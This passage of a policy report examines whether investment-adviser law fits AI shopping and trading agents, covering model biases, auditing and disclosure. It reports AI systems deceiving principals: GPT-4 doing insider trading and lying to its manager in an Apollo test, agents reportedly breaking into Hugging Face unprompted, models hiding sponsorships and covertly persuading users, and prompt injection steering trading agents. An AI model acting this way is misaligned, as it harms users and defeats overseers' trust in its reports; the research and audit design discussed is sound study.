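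The researchers call the pattern a preference for large companies and attribute it to training data, which contains more about such companies. But their score doesn't distinguish a model that kept buying from one that kept selling, so it is better evidence of firm opinions than of favourable ones. Those opinions were hard to change. In a related test, most models changed their answer less than 60 percent of the time, even though the price move predicted in the opposing arguments was three times as large as in the supporting ones.

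Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the recommendations of seven older models were. The index is 0 when every product gets the same amount of money and close to 1 when a few products get nearly all of it. The average for stocks was 0.95. The models consistently favoured Apple and Microsoft, even after the researchers tried prompts meant to reduce the bias. This concentration may be less worrying than it sounds, because an ordinary index fund also puts far more money into Apple and Microsoft than into small companies.

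Models may also favor AI itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five suggestions in several areas of life. AI appeared in 41 percent of the investment lists, although the prompts never mentioned it. Nobody knows the right percentage, so the researchers call this prominence rather than bias. For salaries, they had a better benchmark in actual pay. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10 percent, but the real AI jobs paid less than 3 percent more than the jobs they were matched with. AI developers gain when people invest in AI, but a model could have learned to favor AI from the internet without its developer intending it.

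Other differences between models benefit nobody in particular. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three models a standard investment-risk questionnaire. Llama answered like a conservative investor, Gemini like a moderate one and GPT like a moderately aggressive one. A user who chooses a model may therefore also be choosing an appetite for risk. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites research in which a model's choice between two investments depended on their order in the prompt.

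A commission ban would not address any of these preferences. The duty of care could still cover them, because it concerns the quality of the advice and not the motive. An adviser who recommended Apple to every client out of habit would have trouble showing that the advice was suitable. Trust law takes a similar approach. Most US states have adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which lets trustees delegate investment decisions if they choose the agent carefully, limit its authority and review its work. Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, notes that the act does not define "agent" and concludes that an AI system could probably qualify. He concedes that trustees may struggle to show they chose carefully when they cannot see how a model reaches its decisions.

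The lack of a motive therefore affects how a rule should be written more than it weakens the comparison. An agent might favor AI shares in a way that benefits its developer but that the developer never chose, and a rule based on payments would miss this. Under a rule based on results, the firm would have to test what its agent recommends and correct an unsuitable pattern, whatever the cause. Palkowski's argument applies less well when users connect their own agents, because a user is not a trustee and there may be no firm whose care a court could examine.

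### Scienter

The most serious securities fraud, including insider trading and most market manipulation, requires scienter, an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Davis Polk quotes an earlier part of Hall's series, where he wrote that liability depends on tracing events to particular people and judging what they meant to do and how much they controlled. It also quotes his view that the law on manipulation has always assumed someone who intends to mislead the market. An agent that makes its own plans over days or weeks may leave nobody whose intent a court can assess.

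Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, detected a break-in on 16 July 2026 and reported that an autonomous AI system had carried it out from beginning to end. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, the company did not know whose models were responsible until OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own. No person had told the agents to attack. In September, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* how regulators could respond to a similar incident in the securities markets, and whether anything could replace scienter if no person was behind a financial crime.

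In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, had GPT-4 manage a portfolio for an imaginary firm. The model received messages that the firm badly needed a good quarter, and then a colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. Although the model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, it bought the shares in roughly three out of four runs. It then usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade, and usually repeated the lie when the manager asked directly.

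That model is now several generations old, and the researchers had designed the situation to elicit the behaviour. Later tests suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on the model. In 2024, researchers at the Bank of Italy asked nine models to play the head of a financial firm who could use customers' money to cover the firm's debts, and the models varied widely in how often they did so. In 2025, Apollo researchers trained a simple classifier to detect deception from a Llama model's internal activity. Set to wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary chats, the classifier caught at least 95 percent of deceptive answers across several tests, including a version of the insider-trading scenario. Investigators might one day use such a tool to show that a model was hiding something, but it is unclear whether a court would treat this as evidence of anyone's intent.

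Adviser law avoids much of this difficulty. In the 1963 decision that recognized advisers' fiduciary duty, the Supreme Court held that the SEC did not have to prove that an adviser intended to injure clients. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2019 that negligence is enough under one of the 1940 Act's main antifraud provisions. The Act also requires advisers to maintain and enforce written procedures against the misuse of inside information, and the SEC can penalize weak procedures even if nobody traded illegally. If a registered adviser's AI agent behaved as GPT-4 did in the experiment, the SEC could ask what the firm had done to prevent it.

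The SEC's 2025 settlement with the investment firm Two Sigma is an example of this approach. According to CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a researcher had changed the firm's live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The firm paid $90 million, and the SEC blamed its internal controls. CFA Institute argues that when software makes the trades, the decision that people must answer for is how the system was designed, including its limits and the conditions under which it must stop. The settlement is only a partial answer to Hall, because a person had altered the models.

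Balkin, who proposed information fiduciaries, and Ian Ayres, another Yale law professor, have since suggested a broader answer. They argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards, as negligence law does, and hold the people and companies that use them responsible. Recklessness may also become easier to prove, because after several published experiments on deceptive trading agents, a company that releases a trading agent without testing it for deception will find it harder to say it could not have known the risk.

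Criminal law is the most difficult area, because courts are reluctant to convict anyone without proof of a guilty mind, or scienter. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* predicts that prosecutors may rely more on civil statutes. Scienter is therefore a serious problem for the law on fraud and manipulation, but it supports the adviser comparison, because adviser law is one of the few parts of securities law that can often be applied without it.

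### One model with many users

A human adviser who misjudges a share affects perhaps a few hundred clients, while a popular model could make the same mistake for millions of people within minutes.

Suppose 10,000 customers each use an agent to buy the same share, and each agent is equally likely to buy $100 too much or $100 too little. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the net error is typically about $10,000, or $1 per customer. If every agent uses the same model and makes the same error, the net error is $1 million. An extra $1 million of buying would hardly affect Apple's share price. For a little-known company with $2 million of shares traded a day, it would probably push up the price, and the customers whose orders came last would pay the most.

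Even partly shared errors add up quickly. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for this. If N agents make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. With a correlation of one quarter, the typical error in the example is about $50 per customer, or $500,000 in total. With a million customers, the typical error per customer would fall to 10 cents if the errors were independent, but would stay at about $50 with this correlation.

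Ross and colleagues estimated the correlation by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios and removing the part of each response that corrected a gap between price and value. Averaging any number of models would still leave about half the variance of a single model. More capable models were more alike, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. This suggests that using models from several developers may not solve the problem, though seven models is a small sample.

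The same researchers then had agents trade in a simulated market. When the agents had accurate information, their similarity helped because they all pushed the price toward the share's true value. In another version, each agent also read eight comments per round claiming that the share was worth 25 to 30 percent less than the displayed estimate. Prices ended up five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of random traders. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the effect may have come from agents following instructions rather than judging poorly.

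There is also some evidence from real markets. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, they all recommended buying 97 percent of the time in calm markets and almost as often after a fall. By Zhang's calculation, the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent opinions. This figure partly follows from the unanimity, since models that all recommend buying must be right or wrong together. Zhang also left out recommendations to hold, and DeepSeek recommended selling in more than a quarter of its calls overall. Even so, a user who asked the second and third models to check the first would have learned very little on most of these occasions.

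Other results seem to point the opposite way. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. The two findings are compatible, because people usually herd by copying one another, whereas models can act alike without contact if they learned from similar data. The survey found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) feeds models' measured decisions into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes to cause a crash. It also reports that none of the academic trading systems it rated included the controls that market rules require.

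A defender of the adviser comparison could reply that a famous investor or a widely read newsletter can also move a price. Advisers face a small version of the problem, and often pool orders for the same share so that every client pays the average price. A company that operates an agent could do the same. But an adviser's duties run to each client separately, so an operator could give every user careful and loyal advice and still contribute to a crash without breaching any duty. The comparison fails on this point, and protection has to come from rules for the whole market, such as trading halts and brokers' limits on orders, and perhaps from regulators who measure how similarly the most popular models trade.

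### Text written to influence agents

An agent that reads news, social media and product pages takes in text from people who may want something from its user. Some of it may be false, such as an invented press release. Some may contain instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's, a problem known as prompt injection. A web page can hide these instructions from human readers. A human adviser who found an order to buy a share in the middle of an article would not carry it out.

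*Fin-Bias* (2026) tested how much models depend on opinions in what they read. The models agreed with analysts' ratings significantly more often when the text included those ratings, and the experiments used both real and fake opinions. Larger and more advanced models did not necessarily reason more independently. Misleading content may also come from other software. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled posts on a social feed and learned to mislead another trader that followed the feed's mood, raising its own profit by about 50 percent.

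False press releases fool people too, and swindlers promoted worthless shares long before AI agents existed. A person who plants false text has the intent that fraud law requires, so scienter is less of a problem than finding the culprit. The old requirement to have a reasonable basis for advice also applies well to a company that owes a duty of care. A firm that let its agent buy shares based on anonymous posts would be careless, as would a human adviser who did the same.

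The old rules lack detail because nobody has needed to tell human advisers to distinguish a client's instructions from a sentence in a newspaper. A rule for agents would have to require firms to test them against hostile text, restrict which sources can trigger a trade, and limit how much money an agent can commit before someone notices. Loyalty alone is not enough, because hostile text can make an agent work against its user for a stranger's benefit, even when neither its operator nor its developer gains anything.

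### Shopping and investing

The comparison with advisers is weakest for purchases of goods. Shoppers generally know that a shop wants to sell them something, so a shop assistant who recommends the shop's own brand does not betray their trust. Two funds that track the same index can be compared by cost, but choosing between two lamps also depends on taste, and there is no similar way to prove which one someone should have bought. A buyer can often return a disappointing lamp, while an investor has to sell at whatever price the market offers. Buying a lamp also does not change the price for the next customer, although buying scarce things such as concert tickets can.

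The argument about sellers works for an agent that openly belongs to one shop. It works less well when the agent buys from other companies' websites or presents itself as the user's own assistant, because the user then has less reason to expect a sales pitch. The argument about taste is also incomplete. Choosing a home is largely a matter of taste, yet in many US states a real estate agent who represents a buyer owes that buyer loyalty. The agent doesn't have to find the perfect house, but may not steer the buyer toward one because its seller offers a secret bonus.

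A rule could also leave matters of taste alone. Suppose two shops offer the same box of printer ink with the same delivery date and return policy, one for $40 and the other for $46. Taste cannot explain why an agent would regularly choose the $46 box. Regulators could test agents on identical goods like these and treat other choices more leniently.

The differences between shopping and investing therefore remove the reason for some adviser rules but not others. Rules meant to protect a share's market price have little purpose when someone buys ink. A suitability rule for shopping would need to be much looser, because people are entitled to buy things that are bad value. The reasons for restricting hidden payments are nearly the same for both, though a single bad purchase usually costs less than a badly chosen pension.

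### Product liability, agency law and contract

Critics of the comparison still need some way to hold companies responsible. Hall expects the main legal question to become which system produced an outcome and "who is responsible for putting that system into the market". A similar question arises in product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods.

Under the usual US test, a product has a defective design if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative. The injured person need not prove intent or a relationship of trust. This test suits AI agents in some ways, because a user could sue the developer without showing that it was an adviser, and could point to a safer version that the company could have built. US courts have not settled when software counts as a product, but the larger obstacle is that they generally do not allow product liability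 claims for purely financial losses.

Suppose an agent reads a false press release and buys $2,000 of a thinly traded share, which the user later sells for $800. The user might persuade a court that a simple check of the source would have prevented the purchase, and still recover none of the $1,200 because no one was injured and no property was damaged. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, property damage and lost data, not investment losses.

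Product liability also fits conflicts of interest poorly. An agent that chooses the $46 ink because the shop pays its operator is working as the operator designed it, and a $6 overpayment isn't an injury. The law could change to cover financial losses, but a court would then need a standard for deciding whose interests the agent should have served, which fiduciary duty provides.

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, starts instead from agency law in *Governing AI Agents*. The law probably does not treat software or the company behind it as the user's agent, but Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong when anyone acts for someone else. The agent may know more than the person it serves, interpret instructions too freely, pursue other interests, or pass the work on to others. People have traditionally dealt with these problems by paying agents for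 good results, watching them, and punishing disloyalty.

Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions people cannot interpret. He proposes making agents' activity visible to outsiders, designing agents to take account of people other than their users, and working out who should be liable for the harm agents cause. These proposals keep part of the adviser comparison, because they address the old worries about loyalty and discretion with different methods of enforcement. His concern for people other than the user would also cover crashes, which an adviser's duties do not.

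Relying on contract law would require the least from regulators. Nearly every US state has adopted a statute under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If an agent orders the wrong printer, the shop can therefore usually hold the user to the purchase, subject to its return policy. Whether the agent's operator has to pay depends on its agreement with the user. Operators write these agreements and have an incentive to limit what they owe, but competition could push some to promise refunds for mistakes. Such a promise would help a user who opens the box and finds the wrong printer, but it would do much less for the user who paid $46 for ink and never learned that another shop sold it for $40.

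## Whether AI agents favour the companies that build, run or pay them

Commission bans and duties of loyalty both assume that companies can turn AI agents against their users. Researchers have tested this mainly by offering a language model two products, telling it that one seller pays the operator, and counting how often it picks that seller. Many models favour the paying seller when an operator asks them to, and most shoppers do not notice. These experiments are much weaker evidence of what companies do with the agents they already offer.

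Steering means directing a user to an option because it benefits the operator, the developer or a paying third party. An agent can also pick an overpriced product by mistake, because it missed a small price difference or preferred whatever came first on the page. The seller gains the same amount either way, but a commission ban or a duty of loyalty targets only steering.

### When the operator asks for it

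Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models on an imaginary flight-booking service. The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, suggested giving priority to a few sponsoring airlines but did not require it. A user then asked for a flight, and the model had two options, a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one that cost about half as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

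Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book with a named airline that was not a sponsor. When a model mentioned the sponsored flight anyway, the researchers recorded what it left out. The table gives results for five of the newer models. Its last two columns cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, and the ranges reflect different users and reasoning settings.

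| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out its price | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 0–49% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0–9% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 95–100% |

The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but the models differed in what they recommended and what they omitted. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often of the five, but when it did mention such a flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended sponsored flights most often and also disclosed the sponsorship most often. A model can therefore do well on loyalty and badly on disclosure, so an auditor would have to test them separately.

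In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1 percent of replies, while the other models did so in more than 60 percent.

On average, models also recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users who seemed wealthy and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. The size of the commission, which Wu and colleagues set at 1, 10 or 20 percent, had a less consistent effect. Most models responded more to the flight's cost relative to the user's wealth. A bigger commission may tempt a human adviser more, but with an AI agent the temptation falls on the operator, who decides whether to write the instruction.

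View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions. It adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best one, that a well-off traveller might prefer a better airline, and that the users never asked about sponsorship.

The point about instructions is largely right, since the experiment does not show that any company tells its agents to do this. But obedience does not explain all the results. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time, so an operator could not have made those models loyal to the customer just by instructing them. The point about better airlines is weaker, because sponsorship was random and a better airline was as likely to be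 the cheap option as the expensive one. An investment adviser also has to disclose a conflict whether or not the client asks.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials per model for each test. The open-weight models recommended a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 over one costing $500 to $700 in 47 percent of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 percent. The researchers counted all 200 replies from the OpenAI models and 958 of 1,000 from the others as promoting a payday lender, but they counted any mention of payday lending, including warnings against it. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated an error rate below 2 percent, but even a sample of 30 with no errors could not rule out a rate of around 10 percent.

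Both teams used a language model to score most replies, and Maier and colleagues found that this can easily go wrong. In one early version, their scoring model ran out of space before giving its verdict, and the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7 percent instead of the 65 percent or so they expected. In another, the scoring model's input included the tested model's private reasoning, and it counted sponsors mentioned there as disclosed to the user. The rate of concealment came out at 3 percent instead of about 96 percent. A regulator relying on automated scoring would need to keep the original replies and check some by hand.

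Maier and colleagues found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent on the open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero on the OpenAI models. A user could put this request in an agent's standing instructions, but that helps only people who suspect a problem, and the researchers tested chat replies, not purchases.

### Steering through the questions an assistant asks

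A company can also influence a choice before the agent recommends anything. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) used one model to ask a simulated shopper a question and another to recommend a product based on the answer. The recommending model was not told which product was sponsored.

Suppose headphones A score 9 out of 10 for one feature and 4 for comfort, headphones B score 4 and 10, and both score 6 for battery life. An assistant told to favour B asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the first feature, and a little about comfort, will honestly answer "comfort". The assistant then picks B, which is a reasonable choice given the answer but the wrong product for that shopper.

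Li ran 40 cases, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asking the questions. After neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time. Telling GPT-6 Sol that the platform profited from that product, while asking it to remain helpful, had no effect. Explicitly instructing it to ask one-sided questions raised that share to 70 percent, leaving 12 of the 40 shoppers worse off and none better off.

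GPT-6 Sol did not respond to the mild incentive, which is encouraging because it is much newer than the models in the flight tests. But Li applied the incentive to questions rather than recommendations, and all 40 cases followed the same pattern of two products and three features. GPT-6 Sol might still recommend a sponsored flight if an operator suggested it.

The experiment also shows how an auditor could miss this kind of steering. A scoring model reviewed 20 of the one-sided conversations and rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer, although five were clearly poor choices for the shopper. It also flagged that the question left out an important trade-off in all 20 conversations. An audit therefore has to cover the whole conversation, including the questions.

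### Simulated shops and markets

In simulated shops, agents favour some sellers without being told to. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something suitable for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, they randomly varied position, price, ratings and labels across 500 versions of the page to measure the effect of each separately.

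All three models favoured products in the top row but differed on the columns. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position did not eliminate the position bias.

A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced an agent's chance of choosing a product, from 10 percent to between 8 and 9 percent for a product it would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time. The shop's own "Overall Pick" badge raised the same 10 percent chance to 20 percent with GPT-4.1, 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers estimated these effects with a logit model, in which each feature multiplies the odds that the agent picks the product. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge had a coefficient of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by e^1.06,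 or about 2.9. Odds of 1 to 9 (10 percent) become 2.9 to 9 (24 percent).

Some models also failed to choose the cheaper option when products differed only in price. GPT-4o made this mistake about a quarter of the time when the discount was 1 percent. Mistakes were far less common when the discount was 10 percent.

Nobody instructed the agents to make these mistakes, but a shop could exploit them. The shop decides where products appear and which ones get its badge, so it could sell the top row to advertisers and influence every agent that visits, without paying the agent's operator. The "Sponsored" label would make agents slightly less likely to choose a product, but this would not cancel the benefit of a better position. The operator might have been careless, but not disloyal. Amazon's page layout could therefore still influence an independent agent that shopped there under the AI AGENT Act.

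Sellers can exploit agents' habits too. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but a quarter produced gains of 9 points or more.

A listing's position may matter less when agents do more work. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI agents look at more listings than people do. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly at low reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model do less work before it answers. Extra reasoning usually costs more, so an operator that cut back on it to save money could leave its users more exposed to the effects of position.

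Timing can have a similar effect. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses such as restaurants. All the models tested tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A platform could benefit from this, without changing any offers, by delivering those from paying sellers a moment earlier.

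### Whether people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, while others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

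Of those who used the search page, 22 percent chose a sponsored book, little more than the 20 percent expected by chance. The share was not significantly different, at 27 percent, among participants whose chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61 percent. The five models did not differ significantly, so Claude's relative restraint in the flight test did not carry over to this one, where the instruction was much firmer.

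Only 22 percent of the persuasion group said they noticed any bias. In another group, the model had instructions to hide what it was doing. It persuaded fewer people, but 41 percent still chose a sponsored book and only 15 percent noticed any bias. People who did notice could usually name the promoted books. The researchers scored each participant's detection as the share of the books they named that were really sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing. Even participants who had seen a warning and "Sponsored" labels averaged 35 percent.

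The models seem to have persuaded people largely by making the alternatives look worse. They added caveats to their descriptions of unsponsored books or kept those descriptions short and flat. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did this more. Such steering is hard to spot because each caveat may be fair. To notice it, a user would have to know that the model had left similar caveats out of its description of the sponsored book.

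It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. When offered $1 in place of their book, participants in all groups kept the book at similar rates. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. People might also be more attentive when spending their own money, and choosing a pension fund is very different from choosing a free novel.

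### Evidence from products in use

Companies now have commercial reasons to steer users. Maier and colleagues note that Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI's advertisements in ChatGPT reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. OpenAI says these advertisements do not affect ChatGPT's answers. The experiments above do not test that assurance, because the researchers wrote the commercial instructions themselves and did not test any live product with its company's real instructions.

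User complaints would be weak evidence of whether an AI agent favours a company. If only about one person in five notices when a chatbot is openly trying to persuade them, a company could steer many users and receive few complaints. Investigators would probably need internal records, like those the SEC relied on in the Schwab case.

Outsiders can test for some biases without those records. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) audits whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promote their own developer when users ask which AI model to use for tasks such as coding or mathematics. An auditor cannot remove a payment in such a test but can compare the companies' models. If OpenAI's model recommended OpenAI 50 percent of the time and the other two recommended it 35 percent of the time, the 15-point gap would suggest self-promotion, though it might also arise because OpenAI's model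 has more information about OpenAI's products.

### Auditing an agent with paired requests

Ordinary quality tests are poor at detecting steering. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling models to include advertisements reduced their performance by only about 2 percent on some benchmarks. *Sell Me This Stock* found a similar weakness in tests of investment advice. The researchers ran the same 23-turn conversations twice with each of eight models, once with accurate market data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, between 65 and 99 percent of turns contained recommendations that did not fit the user's risk profile. Quality scores hardly changed, because the usual measure scores relevance without distinguishing risky stocks from safe ones. The study tested manipulated data rather than sponsorship, but comparing the paired conversations revealed a problem that the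 quality scores had missed.

An auditor can use the same method for payments, by giving an agent each request twice and changing only whether a payment is attached to one option. Take the two equally suitable printers from the earlier example, A at $150 and B at $170. The auditor runs 1,000 different requests, once with neither shop paying the operator and once with B's seller paying it a $17 fee. The order of the printers stays the same within each pair of requests but varies at random between pairs. Suppose the agent buys B for 300 requests without the fee and 420 with it.

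| | Buys A with the fee | Buys B with the fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys A without the fee | 540 | 160 | 700 |
| Buys B without the fee | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

With the fee, the agent switched from A to B in 160 cases and from B to A in 40. The measured effect of the fee is the difference, 120 purchases or 12 percentage points. The 40 switches from B to A are probably random, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. The auditor can check this by running the version without the fee twice.

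The 95 percent margin of error depends on the pairs in which the choice changed:

1.96 × √(160 + 40 − 120²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.027

The true effect is therefore likely to be between about 9 and 15 percentage points. If the auditor had used two unrelated sets of 1,000 requests, the margin would have been about 4.2 points instead of 2.7. Both margins assume that the requests are independent. A thousand rewordings of the same ten requests would make the estimate much less certain.

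The extra 120 purchases of B cost users $20 each, or $2,400 in total, and earn the operator an extra $2,040 in fees. The cost to users averages $2.40 per user, give or take about 53 cents. But the agent also bought B 300 times when no commission was paid, and those purchases cost $6 per user, more than twice as much as the steering. A commission ban would save users the $2.40 but not the $6, which the operator could reduce only by improving the agent.

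Detecting smaller effects requires a larger audit. If the fee changed 45 choices towards B and 35 away from it, the effect would be 1 percentage point with a margin of about 1.75 points, so the audit could not distinguish it from zero. With 10,000 requests and the same proportions, the margin would fall to about 0.55 points. An effect of 1 point would cost a million printer buyers $200,000 in total.

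*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models' brand preferences were almost decisive when products were identical but disappeared when quality differed. Fees might work the same way, so an audit should include some requests where the two printers are equally good and some where B is clearly worse.

An operator can run this audit on a copy of its own system, much as the SEC suggested in 2023. An outsider usually cannot switch the payments off, but could work with a seller that turns its advertising on and off on randomly chosen days while the outsider sends requests. That would test the effect of advertising that any seller can buy, such as the sponsored prompts in Amazon's assistant, but not of private agreements between an operator and its partners.

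### What the audit would miss

The result depends on where in the system the auditor removes the payment. If the auditor only deletes the fee from the text the recommending model reads, the assistant may still ask one-sided questions, and the operator's software may still drop shops that don't pay before the model sees them. A preference built in during training would appear in the runs with and without the payment, so a developer that had trained its model to favour a partner could pass the audit. Comparing the agent with models from other developers would help, unless they had learned the same preference.

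An average can also hide steering that affects only some users. In the flight tests, DeepSeek-R1 recommended the sponsored option to well-off users 62 percentage points more often than to poor ones, so an audit that tested only one type of user could have found a large problem or almost none, depending on which type it used. An auditor of a trading agent would need to count trades as well as compare the shares chosen, because Robinhood earns more when customers trade more. An operator might also recognize an auditor's accounts and treat them better, as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test.

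The best evidence would come from experiments on real users. For a random 1 percent of requests, an operator could hide all payments from its agent and from the software that selects products for the agent. It could then check whether those users bought different products, paid different prices or returned purchases more or less often than everyone else. For investments, it would compare trading costs, risk and returns over a year or more. Regulators would also need the operator's instructions, training goals and contracts to find out whether any difference was deliberate. If several large operators ran such tests under outside supervision and found no difference, the case for banning payments to them would be much weaker.

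## Whether disclosure protects users or a duty of loyalty is needed

An AI agent might buy the more expensive of two equally good printers because a shop pays the agent's operator. The law can require the operator to tell users about the payment, or forbid it from putting the payment ahead of their interests. Investment-adviser law does both. Economists and psychologists have studied how each approach affects human advisers and their clients, and since 2025 a few researchers have tested disclosure on AI systems.

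### What advisers must tell their clients

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) is the fullest official account of the adviser's rule. An adviser must eliminate each conflict of interest or disclose it fully and fairly, so that the client can give informed consent. An adviser who tells clients only that it has "conflicts" or "other clients" has not given them enough information to consent.

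The SEC limits how advisers can use the word "may" when they disclose conflicts. An adviser that already receives payments from a fund company cannot write that it "may" receive them, because clients would think the payments were only a possibility. The SEC won a case on this point against the Robare Group, an advisory firm that used the word although it already had a payment agreement. An adviser also cannot put "may" in front of a list of every imaginable conflict, because the list would obscure the real ones. Advisers can use the word for a conflict that does not exist yet but could reasonably arise later.

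The operator of a shopping agent would fail this standard if its terms said only that partners "may compensate us". It would come much closer to meeting the standard if it told the user that the shop selling printer B pays it $17 and the shop selling printer A pays it $6.

The SEC is less strict about consent. A client who receives the disclosure and keeps the account open has usually consented, and the adviser need not check that this particular client understood. But an adviser cannot rely on consent if it knew, or should have known, that the client did not understand. Some conflicts are too complex to explain to an ordinary client, and the adviser must eliminate these or reduce them until it can explain them clearly. The 1940 Act is stricter about principal trades, in which an adviser buys from or sells to its own client, and requires consent to each trade.

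According to the SEC, full disclosure and consent stop a conflict from being a breach in itself, but the adviser must still act in the client's best interest. An adviser who discloses the commission on a fund and then recommends it to a client it does not suit has still breached that duty. The operator of a shopping agent has no such duty, so its users would have to rely almost entirely on disclosure for protection.

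Advisers make most of these disclosures in two documents. Part 2A of Form ADV, the form advisers use to register, is a brochure describing the firm's services, fees and conflicts. Form CRS, the short summary that Coinbase Advisors also has to publish, encourages ordinary investors to ask about conflicts. Clients receive both by the day they sign the contract. That timing suits a firm with a few stable conflicts. An agent that shops at hundreds of websites might have a different conflict with every purchase, including purchases made months after the user clicked through the terms.

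### Experiments on disclosure by people

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. They have also produced much of the evidence that disclosure can backfire.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar briefly and from a distance, then received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, but other advisers earned more when it was high. Only some of the estimators with conflicted advisers knew about this incentive.

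| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

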